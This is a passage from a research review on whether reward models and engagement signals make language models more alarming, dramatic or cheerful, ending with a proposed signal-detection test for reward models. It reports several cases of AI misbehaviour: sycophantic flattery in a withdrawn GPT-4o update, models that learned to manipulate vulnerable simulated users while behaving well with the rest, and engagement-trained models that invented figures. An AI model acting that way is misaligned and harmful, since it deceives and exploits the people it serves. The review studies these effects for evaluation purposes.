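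Sicilia and colleagues suggest that annotators may dislike text about conflict and so teach models to expect less of it. They offer this as a conjecture and did not compare the models with versions from before preference tuning. Tuning alone is also less likely to be responsible because, in a related test of theirs, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat underestimated negative outcomes by only 0.4 points, even though it too had been through chat training. A model that underestimates the risk of a quarrel may still describe one vividly, so a forecasting bias is at most indirect evidence about tone.

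Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, did make a before-and-after comparison, using 11 pairs of base models and their chat versions. They asked each model for the probability that something would succeed and, in a separate prompt, the probability that it would fail. For 60 such scenarios, they calculated

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

and called positive values optimistic. By this measure, post-training moved all four Llama models towards optimism, by 15 to 41 points, and all five Qwen models away from it, by 6 to 16 points. Among 16 finished models, 14 had positive scores. The exceptions were two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

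However, the formula doesn't measure optimism. It equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two answers doesn't change the score. A model gets +15 whether it gives success 60% and failure 55% or the reverse. A model that gives a hopeless venture a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure is very optimistic, but it gets zero. Positive scores mean that a model tends to give high probabilities to whatever outcome the question names, good or bad. The results are still a useful warning that post-training can raise the score in one model family and lower it in another, but they are not evidence that it makes models more hopeful.

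### How models rate gains and losses

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested more recent models for negativity bias. They told each model that it might win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble and asked how the result would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The answers show how strongly a model associates emotional language with a good or bad event, but they are not evidence that models feel anything.

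Eight of the nine tuned models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, the opposite of a negativity bias. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at nearly the maximum of +50, but losses of the same size at about −25. People in an earlier experiment with the same design rated the two about equally. The ninth model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more intensely than gains for amounts below about £2, and gains more intensely for amounts above that.

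The preference for gains depended on how the researchers asked. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, one rated gains and losses almost equally and the other rated losses slightly more intensely. The asymmetry also largely disappeared when models chose between gambles instead of rating feelings. So a chatbot that is more expressive about good news than bad in a single reply could still weigh the two evenly when comparing them.

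Preference tuning is an obvious possible cause of the asymmetry, since annotators often favour positive language. Marks and Vollberg therefore included one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and it had the same asymmetry, with average ratings of about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. They suggest that models may learn the asymmetry from ordinary writing, in which positive words outnumber negative ones. The comparison is preliminary because the base model answered differently worded prompts and the study did not include a tuned version of the same size. Tuning is still unlikely to be the only cause, but the comparison can't show whether it strengthened or weakened the asymmetry.

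### Tension and conflict in stories

Most studies have found less drama in model-written stories than in human ones. If tuning rewarded drama, one would expect model-written stories to have plenty of it, because a request for a story usually leaves the amount of conflict open.

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared plot summaries of recent films from Wikipedia with summaries that GPT-4 wrote from the same titles, genres and opening situations. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis classified 440 of the summaries by the rise and fall of the main character's fortunes. Those fortunes steadily declined in 14.6% of the human summaries and 1.3% of GPT-4's, and steadily rose in 4.4% and 13.0%, respectively.

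GPT-4's plots also reached the major setback and the climax earlier, which left less room for suspense. To measure emotion, Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 name three adjectives for the main character's feelings in each sentence, then looked up each adjective's valence and arousal in a word list. The human stories were more negative and more intense, particularly in the second half. They mention RLHF as one possible explanation, but comparing GPT-4 with human writers doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Film plots are also a demanding standard, because films without commercial appeal rarely get made.

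Relationships between characters were also more positive in models' stories than in human ones in one study. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (Nonaka and Perry, 2025) compared about 1,000 science-fiction stories by four models from OpenAI and Google with 168 human-written ones from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. A program linked characters who appeared in the same passages and classified each link as positive or negative. The share of positive links, converted from the published averages, was 83% for GPT-4o, 62% to 69% for the other three models, and 47% for the human writers.

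A link between two characters counted as negative if the passages where both appeared had a negative tone. This mixes conflict with danger, since two close friends caught in a storm might count as enemies. The human stories also came from another era, and the models followed a fixed template to plan their plots. The study included no base models, so the contrast between human and model stories could reflect any of these differences as well as tuning.

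*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures a story's tension directly, by how often a language model fails to predict the ending. After each sentence, the model writes 100 possible endings, and a second model judges how many match the real one.

| Stories | Failed predictions, whole story | Failed predictions, last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Tell Me a Story, by amateur writers | 69.3% | 31.1% |
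| StoryStar, by amateur writers | 65.6% | 37.5% |
| Ten leading language models | 63.0% | 21.5% |

The endings of the models' stories were thus predictable early on. However, a language model made the predictions, and it may find other models' stories easier to predict simply because models write alike. Five expert readers' rankings of six stories had a correlation of 0.66 with the measure's, but a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance with so few stories. An unpredictable ending is also only one part of drama, since a quiet story can have one and a violent story may not.

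Better planning removed much of the difference. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 first planned what to reveal and what to withhold, the share of failed predictions rose from 60.6% to 74.9%. Tian and colleagues had likewise made GPT-4's stories more suspenseful by having it plan the turning points. These models can evidently write tense stories but do not by default. That is consistent with tuning that favours calm stories, which would make tense ones less likely but still possible. It is equally consistent with base models that seldom write tense stories without a plan.

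Sui and colleagues also warn developers who use language models in place of human annotators that AI judges tend to reward urgent language and explicit mentions of emotion over real suspense. On a widely used creative-writing test, an AI judge gave the leading models' stories 82 to 84 points and three of the best stories from *The New Yorker* 79. None of the 22 criteria measures tension. If Sui and colleagues are right, tuning models on such judges' scores could produce stories that sound more dramatic but have equally predictable plots.

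Neither this research nor the earlier story studies tested a model before and after tuning. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, came closer by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model read the beginning of a published story and wrote the next sentence. Sui then measured how unlikely the author's actual next sentence was under the model, relative to the model's own sentence.

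On stories from *The New Yorker*, this ratio was higher after tuning for nine of eleven models and slightly lower for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small. For Gemma 3 4B it rose from 2.21 to 3.90, meaning the model's writing became much more predictable compared with the author's. The effect of tuning on predictability depends partly on the measure used. On a second measure, which Sui considers more reliable because it allows for a model's familiarity with its own style, the gap between model and author narrowed for Qwen3 4B and two of the three Gemma models.

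Predictability doesn't measure tone, since a model's writing could become both more predictable and gloomier. Comparing tuned models with base models also doesn't separate the reward model's effect from that of supervised training. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compares checkpoints from separate stages of training, including SFT, DPO and PPO, on story writing, and concludes that the effect of each stage depends on the training recipe and the size of the model. Researchers could test premise 5 much better by measuring the valence, arousal and conflict of stories from these checkpoints.

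The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes generated stories as often clustering at high valence and low arousal, but it also cites a study in which GPT-4's stories were statistically indistinguishable from highly rated human ones in authenticity, empathy and emotional engagement. These findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because a story can move its readers without much conflict.

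### Retelling and the survival of threats

One set of experiments suggests a negativity bias. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had ChatGPT-3 retell stories from earlier studies of human memory, then retell its own versions. In five preregistered experiments, it favoured much the same content as people do. It retained negative and threat-related details better than other details, and did the same with social information, gender stereotypes and biologically impossible ideas.

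The result means something different for a chatbot than for a person, because people in a transmission chain have to remember the story, and bad news may survive because it is memorable. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such research, describes the chatbot's task as summarising the same material. The model has the text in front of it and doesn't forget anything, so its omissions depend on what it treats as important. The review takes the result as a sign that human biases are present in the writing models train on. Acerbi and Stubbersfield also suggest that such content is widespread in the training data.

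ChatGPT showed this bias even after RLHF. But nobody ran the same experiments on the base model, so the bias could have been stronger, weaker or absent before tuning. Blaming the reward model is therefore unjustified, as it is for cheerful stories.

Keeping a threat in a summary can also be good judgment. A comment on the experiments in PsyPost (2023) gives the example of a model that advises climbers, which should give weight to a storm forecast. A model that summarises the news should not exaggerate threats, however. The experiments measured which details the summaries kept, and a summary can keep a detail while wording it more calmly than the original.

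In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) took 116 short stories that people had written to be happy or sad to different degrees. ChatGPT retold each story three times in succession, working from the previous version each time. Readers' ratings of the stories' overall emotion stayed very stable across the retellings, although the first one shortened the stories drastically. People's retellings were just as emotionally stable, even though they added far more new material. So ChatGPT may tend to keep threatening details when it has to choose what to keep, without making the story as a whole darker.

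The difference could matter more when models rewrite one another's text. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) warns that biases too small to notice in one output can build up over repeated exchanges. A tendency already present in base models could grow this way without a reward model. To test whether a tendency comes from the base model or from later tuning, researchers could run the retelling experiments on a base model, its SFT version and its RLHF version, and score which details survive and the tone in which each model reports them.

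## Training on clicks, votes and other audience reactions

Premise 2 links what grips people to what they judge better. The argument doesn't depend on this link when a developer trains on an audience signal such as clicks, votes or shares. If people open or share negative text more often, a model could learn to write it even if nobody would call it better. This makes the argument stronger for some signals, but the evidence for others, including the heart and thumbs-up buttons in chat applications, points to cheerfulness and flattery.

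Training on audience reactions is more likely to favour dramatic content if the signal counts angry reactions as successes. Suppose that out of 100 readers, a calm post gets approving replies from six and furious replies from one, while a dramatic post gets four approving replies and five furious ones. The dramatic post wins by nine to seven if the developer counts all replies, but loses by six to four if the developer counts only approving ones. Twitter's ranking algorithm, which Milli and colleagues audited, optimised for the first kind of signal. *RLNVR* (2025), which describes a system trained on social media engagement, warns that such a model may learn to write sensational or "clickbait" content, but does not measure this effect.

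### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. For the posts, El and Zou instructed the models to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts". Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

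OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters. The model in training wrote two drafts for each item, and every character commented on both and chose one. The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to reproduce the draft that most characters chose, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the characters' comments, which could help it learn what they liked about a draft. Neither method used a separate reward model.

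The paper's abstract reports that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, and that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The gains in engagement and vote share are percentage points above an even split, so a 7.5% gain in engagement means the trained model's posts beat the original model's 57.5% of the time. The increases in bad behaviour are relative to base rates that were often low.

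| Reported increase | Model and method | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in posts, 188.6% | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts, 16.3% | Qwen, text feedback | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Populist rhetoric in speeches, 12.5% | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.69% | 30.01% |
| Disinformation in speeches, 22.3% | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% | 6.97% |
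| Misrepresentation in sales pitches, 14.0% | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The 188.6% increase is about 32 more posts out of 1,024. The 14.0% increase is about three more sales pitches, which could easily be due to chance. The election figures come from different models. Llama gained the 4.9 points of vote share, and its populist rhetoric rose by 8.5%. The version of Qwen with 12.5% more populist rhetoric gained only 2.4 points.

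"Disinformation" here means any number or quantitative claim that the source text did not contain. For example, one post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the source article reported at least 78. Inventing a figure is a serious fault in a news post, but it isn't necessarily dramatic. The populism measure is closer to conflict, because it is based on charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". In one example, the original model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, and the trained versions wrote that the candidate opposed "the radical progressive left's assault" on it.

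Populist rhetoric also increased more consistently than disinformation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and urban or rural residence instead of by biography. Populist rhetoric rose by 1.4 to 5.9 percentage points for both models, under both training methods and with both audiences. Disinformation in posts rose for Qwen in three of the four combinations of training method and audience, but fell for Llama in all four.

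The effect of choosing between two drafts can be calculated. If a share a of drafts has some feature, and those drafts win a fraction w of comparisons against drafts without it, the share among the winners is

a + a(1 − a)(2w − 1)

This assumes that a is the same for every item. An audience that picked the populist draft in about 58% of mixed pairs would account for Qwen's rise from 26.7% to 30.0%. But even an audience that always picked the draft with a given feature could at most double that feature's share, and invented figures in Qwen's posts nearly tripled. The baseline was only about 17 posts and may have been low by chance. If it wasn't, the training must have added some of the invented figures in another way, perhaps by making posts more specific in general.

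A more basic limitation is that the audience included no people. GPT-4o mini made the choices while playing assigned characters, and the two published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. If the model associates voters with a liking for talk of enemies, training on its choices will produce such talk whether or not real voters like it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication.

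The experiment is therefore evidence that a preference in the training signal can affect a model's writing even when the model is told to be faithful, but it doesn't show that people have that preference. The characters also read two complete messages before choosing, which is more like annotation than scrolling through a feed.

### Reddit votes and heart reactions

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used Reddit users' votes to train a reward model on about 400,000 comments. They labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. The reward model predicted these labels correctly 71% of the time. They then used it to tune six language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

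When they tuned the models on ordinary chat prompts, toxicity fell for five of the six and hardly changed for the sixth. When they used Reddit conversations as prompts, it rose for three and fell for three. Training on Reddit votes therefore did not consistently make the models more hostile, even though many Reddit discussions are hostile. One reason may be that downvotes reduce a comment's score, so a comment that enrages most readers scores badly. But a toxicity test would miss gloomy or alarming answers that are politely worded, and Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favoured answers that emphasised harms.

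Truthfulness fell more consistently. All six models did worse on a test of common misconceptions after tuning on ordinary prompts. Scott and Roberts write that scores fell in every condition, but in their figures three models improved after tuning on Reddit conversations. Rewarding comments that sound right to a crowd could increase both unwarranted alarm and unwarranted reassurance.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against equating audience signals with drama. Users of Meta's chatbot could put a heart on a reply, and researchers at the company trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a version that gave hearts a small weight received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and one with a larger weight received 28% more. About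 one message in a thousand had received a heart in the data they collected, so at that rate a 28% increase would mean roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages.

The most visible change was that the chatbot's tone became "more positive and bubbly". Training it too strongly to earn heart reactions also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often used hearts to close a conversation warmly. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which users seldom give hearts. It could also give low scores to unwelcome medical warnings.

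A heart is a positive signal by design, so this result doesn't show that all user feedback favours cheerfulness. Han and colleagues chose it partly because it was associated with encouraging replies. They also found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, so a company that wants to keep users might still choose it. The correlation doesn't establish that cheerful replies made users return.

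Whether a user continues a conversation is a more ambiguous signal, since people may reply because the answer delighted, angered or worried them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used this signal for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight new models Meta released increased engagement. But annotators' preferences remained the main reward, because the researchers found data on users' behaviour too noisy. They used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples.

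The annotators in this work ranked replies by how engaging they were, which makes their rankings more like an audience's reactions. A developer can therefore reintroduce a reward for gripping text through the instructions to annotators, without training on clicks.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

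The users who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".

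User ratings apparently helped make ChatGPT more pleasing rather than gloomier or more quarrelsome in general, which suggests that not all audience signals reward drama. But OpenAI also lists "fueling anger" and "reinforcing negative emotions" among the update's effects. A user who is furious with a colleague may be pleased by an answer that makes the colleague sound worse. This is consistent with people rewarding answers that match their mood.

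It is unclear from this episode how much of the change came from the ratings, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

A test of average tone could also easily miss a model that had learned to inflame only its most receptive users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest. Because the users were simulated, the 2% is not an estimate for real products.

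### What models choose for a feed

A language model can also select posts that people have written. Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash lists of 100 posts from Twitter, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the top ten. They used six prompts. One was just "Rank these posts". In the others, they asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, generate engagement, inform people or start a debate.

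The researchers ran 100 trials for each of the 54 combinations of model, platform and prompt. In total, the models chose 54,000 posts from lists containing 540,000. The researchers then compared the chosen posts with the full lists, using automatic scores for polarisation, toxicity and sentiment.

The models usually favoured posts with higher polarisation scores, and the neutral prompt produced the second-largest preference. Pagan and colleagues conclude that a prompt without an explicit goal isn't a neutral baseline. But their polarisation score closely follows a simpler property, whether a post is about news and social concerns. Such posts made up 45% of the Twitter collection, 78% of Bluesky's and 82% of Reddit's, and the average polarisation scores were 0.45, 0.80 and 0.82 respectively. The preference for polarised posts and the preference for news and social concerns also changed together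 across prompts. The last column of the table averages the published changes for the three platforms.

| Prompt | Change in polarisation score (0 to 1) | Change in share of news and social concern |
|---|---|---|
| Start a debate | +0.23 | +25 points |
| Neutral | +0.21 | +22 points |
| Generate engagement | +0.16 | +17 points |
| Inform people | +0.15 | +13 points |

The models may therefore have been choosing news over posts about daily life, rather than heated posts over calm ones on the same subject. A preference for news could still fill a feed with political disputes, even though it wouldn't be a preference for drama.

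The results for sentiment are harder to attribute to topic. When asked for posts that would generate engagement, all three models chose more negative ones. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average shift was −0.15 for Claude, −0.13 for Gemini and −0.03 for GPT-4o mini. Asking for informative posts also increased the share of news, but it shifted the selection slightly towards positive posts. Asking for "popular/viral" posts gave more positive and less polarised selections than asking for engagement.

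The study measured what models selected when prompted and didn't test a reward model. The models saw only the text, without its likes or shares, so their choices under the engagement prompt are predictions about what people react to. A model could learn from ordinary writing that bad news gets attention and use that knowledge when asked, without tending to write negative answers. The study also didn't compare the models with versions from before preference tuning, so it can't show whether human feedback made them more or less likely to choose negative text.

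### Whether chatbots calm public debate

Several writers argued in 2026 that chatbots moderate public debate while social media inflames it. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes the writer Dan Williams, who calls language models "a technocratising force" because they return influence to expert opinion. In this view, social media had given more power to the beliefs and communication styles of the general public.

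Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, links this difference to business models. Feeds earn money from engagement, while chatbots answer questions, and their developers' most important customers are businesses that need accurate answers. Kotran cites a survey in which 42% of American adults said they used chatbots to search for information. Any moderating effect would depend on people using chatbots instead of feeds, and many people use both.

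The best-known evidence is Burn-Murdoch's *Financial Times* article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. It used survey responses on policy and society to test how popular chatbots would influence people with different views. Grok moved conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left. On average, all four moved people with extreme views towards more moderate ones. Burn-Murdoch reports that this held after allowing for the chatbots' tendency to agree with users.

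Writing in UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch objects that the analysis used language models to play the users. Rosen-Birch says it then calculated each user's final opinion by weighting the original view at 80% and the chatbot's answer at 20%. On a ten-point scale, a user at 10 who received an answer at 6 would end at 9.2. With these fixed weights, any answer less extreme than the user's view counts as moderation. The analysis can therefore show which way a chatbot's answers lean relative to its users' views, but not whether, or how far, real people would change their opinions.

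Experiments with people show that chatbots can reduce polarisation. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), 1,035 people discussed their most polarised political positions with chatbots that opposed them. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*, a chatbot that acknowledged the other side, asked questions and paraphrased what people said made their views less extreme and reduced their hostility to opponents. However, the researchers designed these chatbots to disagree, which ordinary chatbots often don't do.

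*Designed to Agree* also cites a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, which found that AI was nearly three times less likely than social platforms to make users doubt their beliefs. Greater certainty needn't mean more extreme views, but the finding fits poorly with the idea that chatbots reliably draw people away from extreme views.

In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel accept that purpose-built chatbots can help, but expect commercial ones to change. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and Brady and Finkel argue that advertising income rewards whatever keeps people talking. They expect a chatbot optimised for engagement to validate users' political grievances. Their forecast is based on the history of social media, but the GPT-4o update shows that user feedback can contribute to that kind of behaviour.

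The two sides are partly discussing different training signals. Today's chatbots could moderate opinion because developers rely heavily on considered judgments and rules about accuracy, and they could lose that effect if developers gave more weight to engagement. The quality of a discussion can conflict with the amount of it. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on simulated social media sites. Summaries written by AI improved people's comments but reduced engagement, so a developer who optimised for engagement would have had a reason to remove the summaries.

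### Which reactions should reward drama

Replies, shares and time spent reading are the signals most likely to reward drama, particularly for public posts about politics. They include attention from people who hate a post as well as from people who like it. The Twitter audit is the best evidence because it measured real users' reactions to a deployed system, but that system only ranked posts and didn't write them.

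Negative wording has a less predictable effect on clicks, since the small effect found at Upworthy did not hold on average across other news platforms. A model trained on clicks might learn to withhold information more readily than to be negative.

People probably give votes, hearts and thumbs-up ratings to whatever they approve of. In a political community that may be an attack on a shared enemy, while in a private conversation it is more often warmth or agreement. These ratings are likely to favour negative answers mainly when the user is already angry or afraid. A private answer also doesn't have to compete with other posts for attention, because the user asked for it.

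Rewarding continued conversation could either favour or discourage negative and dramatic answers. If a user asks whether a three-day headache might be a brain tumour, for example, a clear answer with proportionate advice may end the conversation, while a vaguely ominous one could prompt five more questions. If a developer rewarded the number of messages, the ominous answer would then score higher, even though the user might have given the clear one a heart reaction.

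## Testing a reward model for unwarranted alarm and correcting it

A developer who suspects that a reward model favours alarming answers has to decide what the scores should be before correcting them. When an alarming answer and a calm one give the same facts, the alarming one should score higher only if the danger warrants alarm, and lower otherwise. Someone with severe chest pain needs an urgent answer, while someone with a mild headache usually needs a calm one. Scoring both tones equally would not train the policy to treat these users differently.

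### When alarm is warranted

Doctors face a similar problem when they decide whom to send to an emergency department. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, divide the decision into the probability p that a patient needs emergency care and the cost of missing an emergency relative to the cost of an unnecessary referral. If a miss costs R times as much, a referral is worthwhile when

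p · R > 1 − p, or p > 1/(R + 1)

The threshold is 17% if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, 9% if it is ten times as bad, and 1% if it is a hundred times as bad. Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio is correct, since a remote clinic and a crowded city hospital may reasonably choose different ones.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms, but false alarms also do harm. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) warns that overly alarming diagnoses can cause anxiety and stress. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites research on alert fatigue among clinicians and on the delays that crowding causes in emergency departments. It also cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people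 could have managed at home. Because these errors run in opposite directions, a measure of the service's average level of alarm could have hidden both.

A harder case to judge is a symptom with a 2% chance of being an emergency. Going to hospital is worthwhile only if missing an emergency is more than 49 times as bad as making an unnecessary trip, which may be true if the emergency is often fatal. The advice should depend on both the probability of an emergency and the harm from each mistake, but how likely the response makes an emergency sound should depend only on the probability. For example, it could say, "This is probably harmless, but go to hospital tonight, because the rare exception can be fatal."

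A summary of grim news should match the severity of its source. "Gunmen killed 40 people" is better than both "a tragic incident affected 40 people" and "an unimaginable bloodbath claimed 40 innocent souls". A test that compares only the plain version with the lurid one would miss a reward model that prefers the euphemism, so the test also needs a softened version.

If a user asks for a tragedy, there is no real danger, and the response should be judged against the request. A reward model that scores a last-minute rescue above the hero's death penalises the policy for doing what the user asked. For harsh criticism, the verdict has to be judged separately from its delivery. If a business will run out of money by March under the user's plan, a good answer has to include that fact, whether the user wants it put bluntly or gently.

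The right level of alarm can also change during a conversation. Hua and colleagues give the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The best reply asks for the missing details and adds brief safety precautions. In their tests, models given a short instruction to be safe and action-oriented asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases where that was the correct step. Prompts like this should form a separate group, because neither an alarmed nor a reassuring answer is right yet.

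### Designing the test

The test needs counterfactual pairs that keep the facts, advice and length as nearly constant as possible. It should vary valence, arousal and conflict separately, because a reward model could penalise gloom and still reward urgency. For a user whose chest pain is spreading to one arm, the versions might be:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Calm | "Chest pain that spreads to the arm can mean a heart attack. Please call an ambulance now." |
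| Higher arousal | "Chest pain that spreads to the arm can mean a heart attack! Call an ambulance right now!" |
| More negative | "Sadly, chest pain that spreads to the arm can mean a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." |
| More conflict | "Chest pain that spreads to the arm can mean a heart attack. Ignore doubters. Call an ambulance now." |

Researchers would compare each of the other versions with the calm one. In the calculations below, "alarmed version" means the one with higher arousal.

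Half the prompts should warrant alarm and half should not. Experts should sort the prompts before anyone sees the scores, though the experts will often disagree. In the ChatGPT Health study, physicians were unsure whether 384 of 960 cases needed immediate emergency care, and the main analysis left those cases out. A test of tone should include uncertain cases but report them separately.

A language model can write the versions, using Reber and colleagues' method of rewriting each text twice to cancel unwanted changes. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews this way cost them only about $60, so human judgments would be the main expense. They also distinguish between the effects of removing a feature from answers that have it and adding it to answers that lack it. These effects could differ greatly for alarm, because answers that are already alarming may mostly concern real dangers. A test that only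 added alarm to calm answers could therefore miss how the reward model scores warranted alarm.

People and the reward model should judge the same pairs, as they did for jargon and other features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Comparing the model's choices with those of ordinary annotators would show whether they share its bias. Annotators may also misjudge the danger, so a comparison with experts would show whether the bias is harmful.

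The number of pairs depends on the smallest preference that the researchers want to detect. To distinguish a 55% preference from 50%, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level, they need

n = [(1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.55 · 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

independent pairs. A 60% preference would take about 190 pairs and a 52% preference about 4,900. Testing three features on both kinds of prompt at the 55% level would take 4,680 pairs, or 1,560 prompts with three pairs each. Several rewrites of the same answer don't count as independent pairs. If each prompt had five pairs for the same feature and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the researchers would need three times as many pairs.

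Comparing the reward model with people takes more data, because both rates are uncertain. Distinguishing a 55% preference in the model from a 50% preference in people would take about 1,560 pairs if their choices were unrelated, and fewer if they tended to agree.

### Separating sensitivity from a lean towards alarm

Suppose a reward model prefers the alarmed version in 80% of the cases where alarm is warranted and 40% of the cases where it isn't. The average of 60% suggests a mild preference for alarm but doesn't show how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of case.

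Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell cases apart from the tendency to favour one response. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of when to use a software tool, in which two language models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

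For a reward model, the evidence is the score of the alarmed version minus the score of the calm version. Researchers can compare these gaps between prompts, unlike raw scores. The model prefers the alarmed version when the gap is above zero. Let H be how often this happens on warranted prompts and F how often it happens on unwarranted ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.25 for 40%. The model in the example therefore has a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about −0.29.

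The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average gap on warranted prompts and the average gap on unwarranted ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means the model leans towards alarm. With the same sensitivity and no lean, the model would prefer the alarmed version in about 71% of warranted cases and 29% of unwarranted ones. All the rates in the next table are invented.

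| Judge | Prefers alarm when warranted | Prefers alarm when unwarranted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model in the example | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| Reward model indifferent to tone | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Human experts | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | −0.22 |
| Example model after a flat penalty on alarm | 52% | 15% | 1.1 | +0.51 |

Neutrality is a poor target because the indifferent model has no lean but can't distinguish a heart attack from a headache. The experts lean towards alarm almost as much as the reward model does, so the reward model's main fault is low sensitivity. A developer who saw only its 40% rate on unwarranted prompts could easily mistake this fault for an excessive lean towards alarm.

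A criterion of zero isn't always best either. Let w be the share of prompts that warrant alarm. If the gaps follow bell curves of equal width, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c = ln[(1 − w) / (w · R)] / d′

When half the prompts warrant alarm and a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion for the example model is about −1.5, a strong lean towards alarm. If only one prompt in ten warrants alarm, the best criterion is about +0.5, a lean away from alarm. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt is good for measuring sensitivity, but a developer needs data on real users to choose the criterion.

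These formulas are approximations. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that the evidence behind language models' answers spread more widely for one kind of case than for the other, and the same may be true of reward models. Researchers can check this directly, because a reward model gives the size of each gap as well as its sign. Dong and colleagues also warn that criteria measured on different benchmarks can't be compared, because a criterion depends on the mix of examples. This is another reason to have people and the reward model judge the same pairs.

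### Changing the data or the guidelines

If a reward model's sensitivity is right and only its criterion is wrong, a uniform adjustment may be enough. If its sensitivity is too low, it needs to learn which dangers are real. Dong and colleagues' results for language models fit this distinction. Shifting the models' internal activity moved the criterion, and training a model to imitate its own shifted version made the change permanent without significantly changing sensitivity. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity but also moved the criterion.

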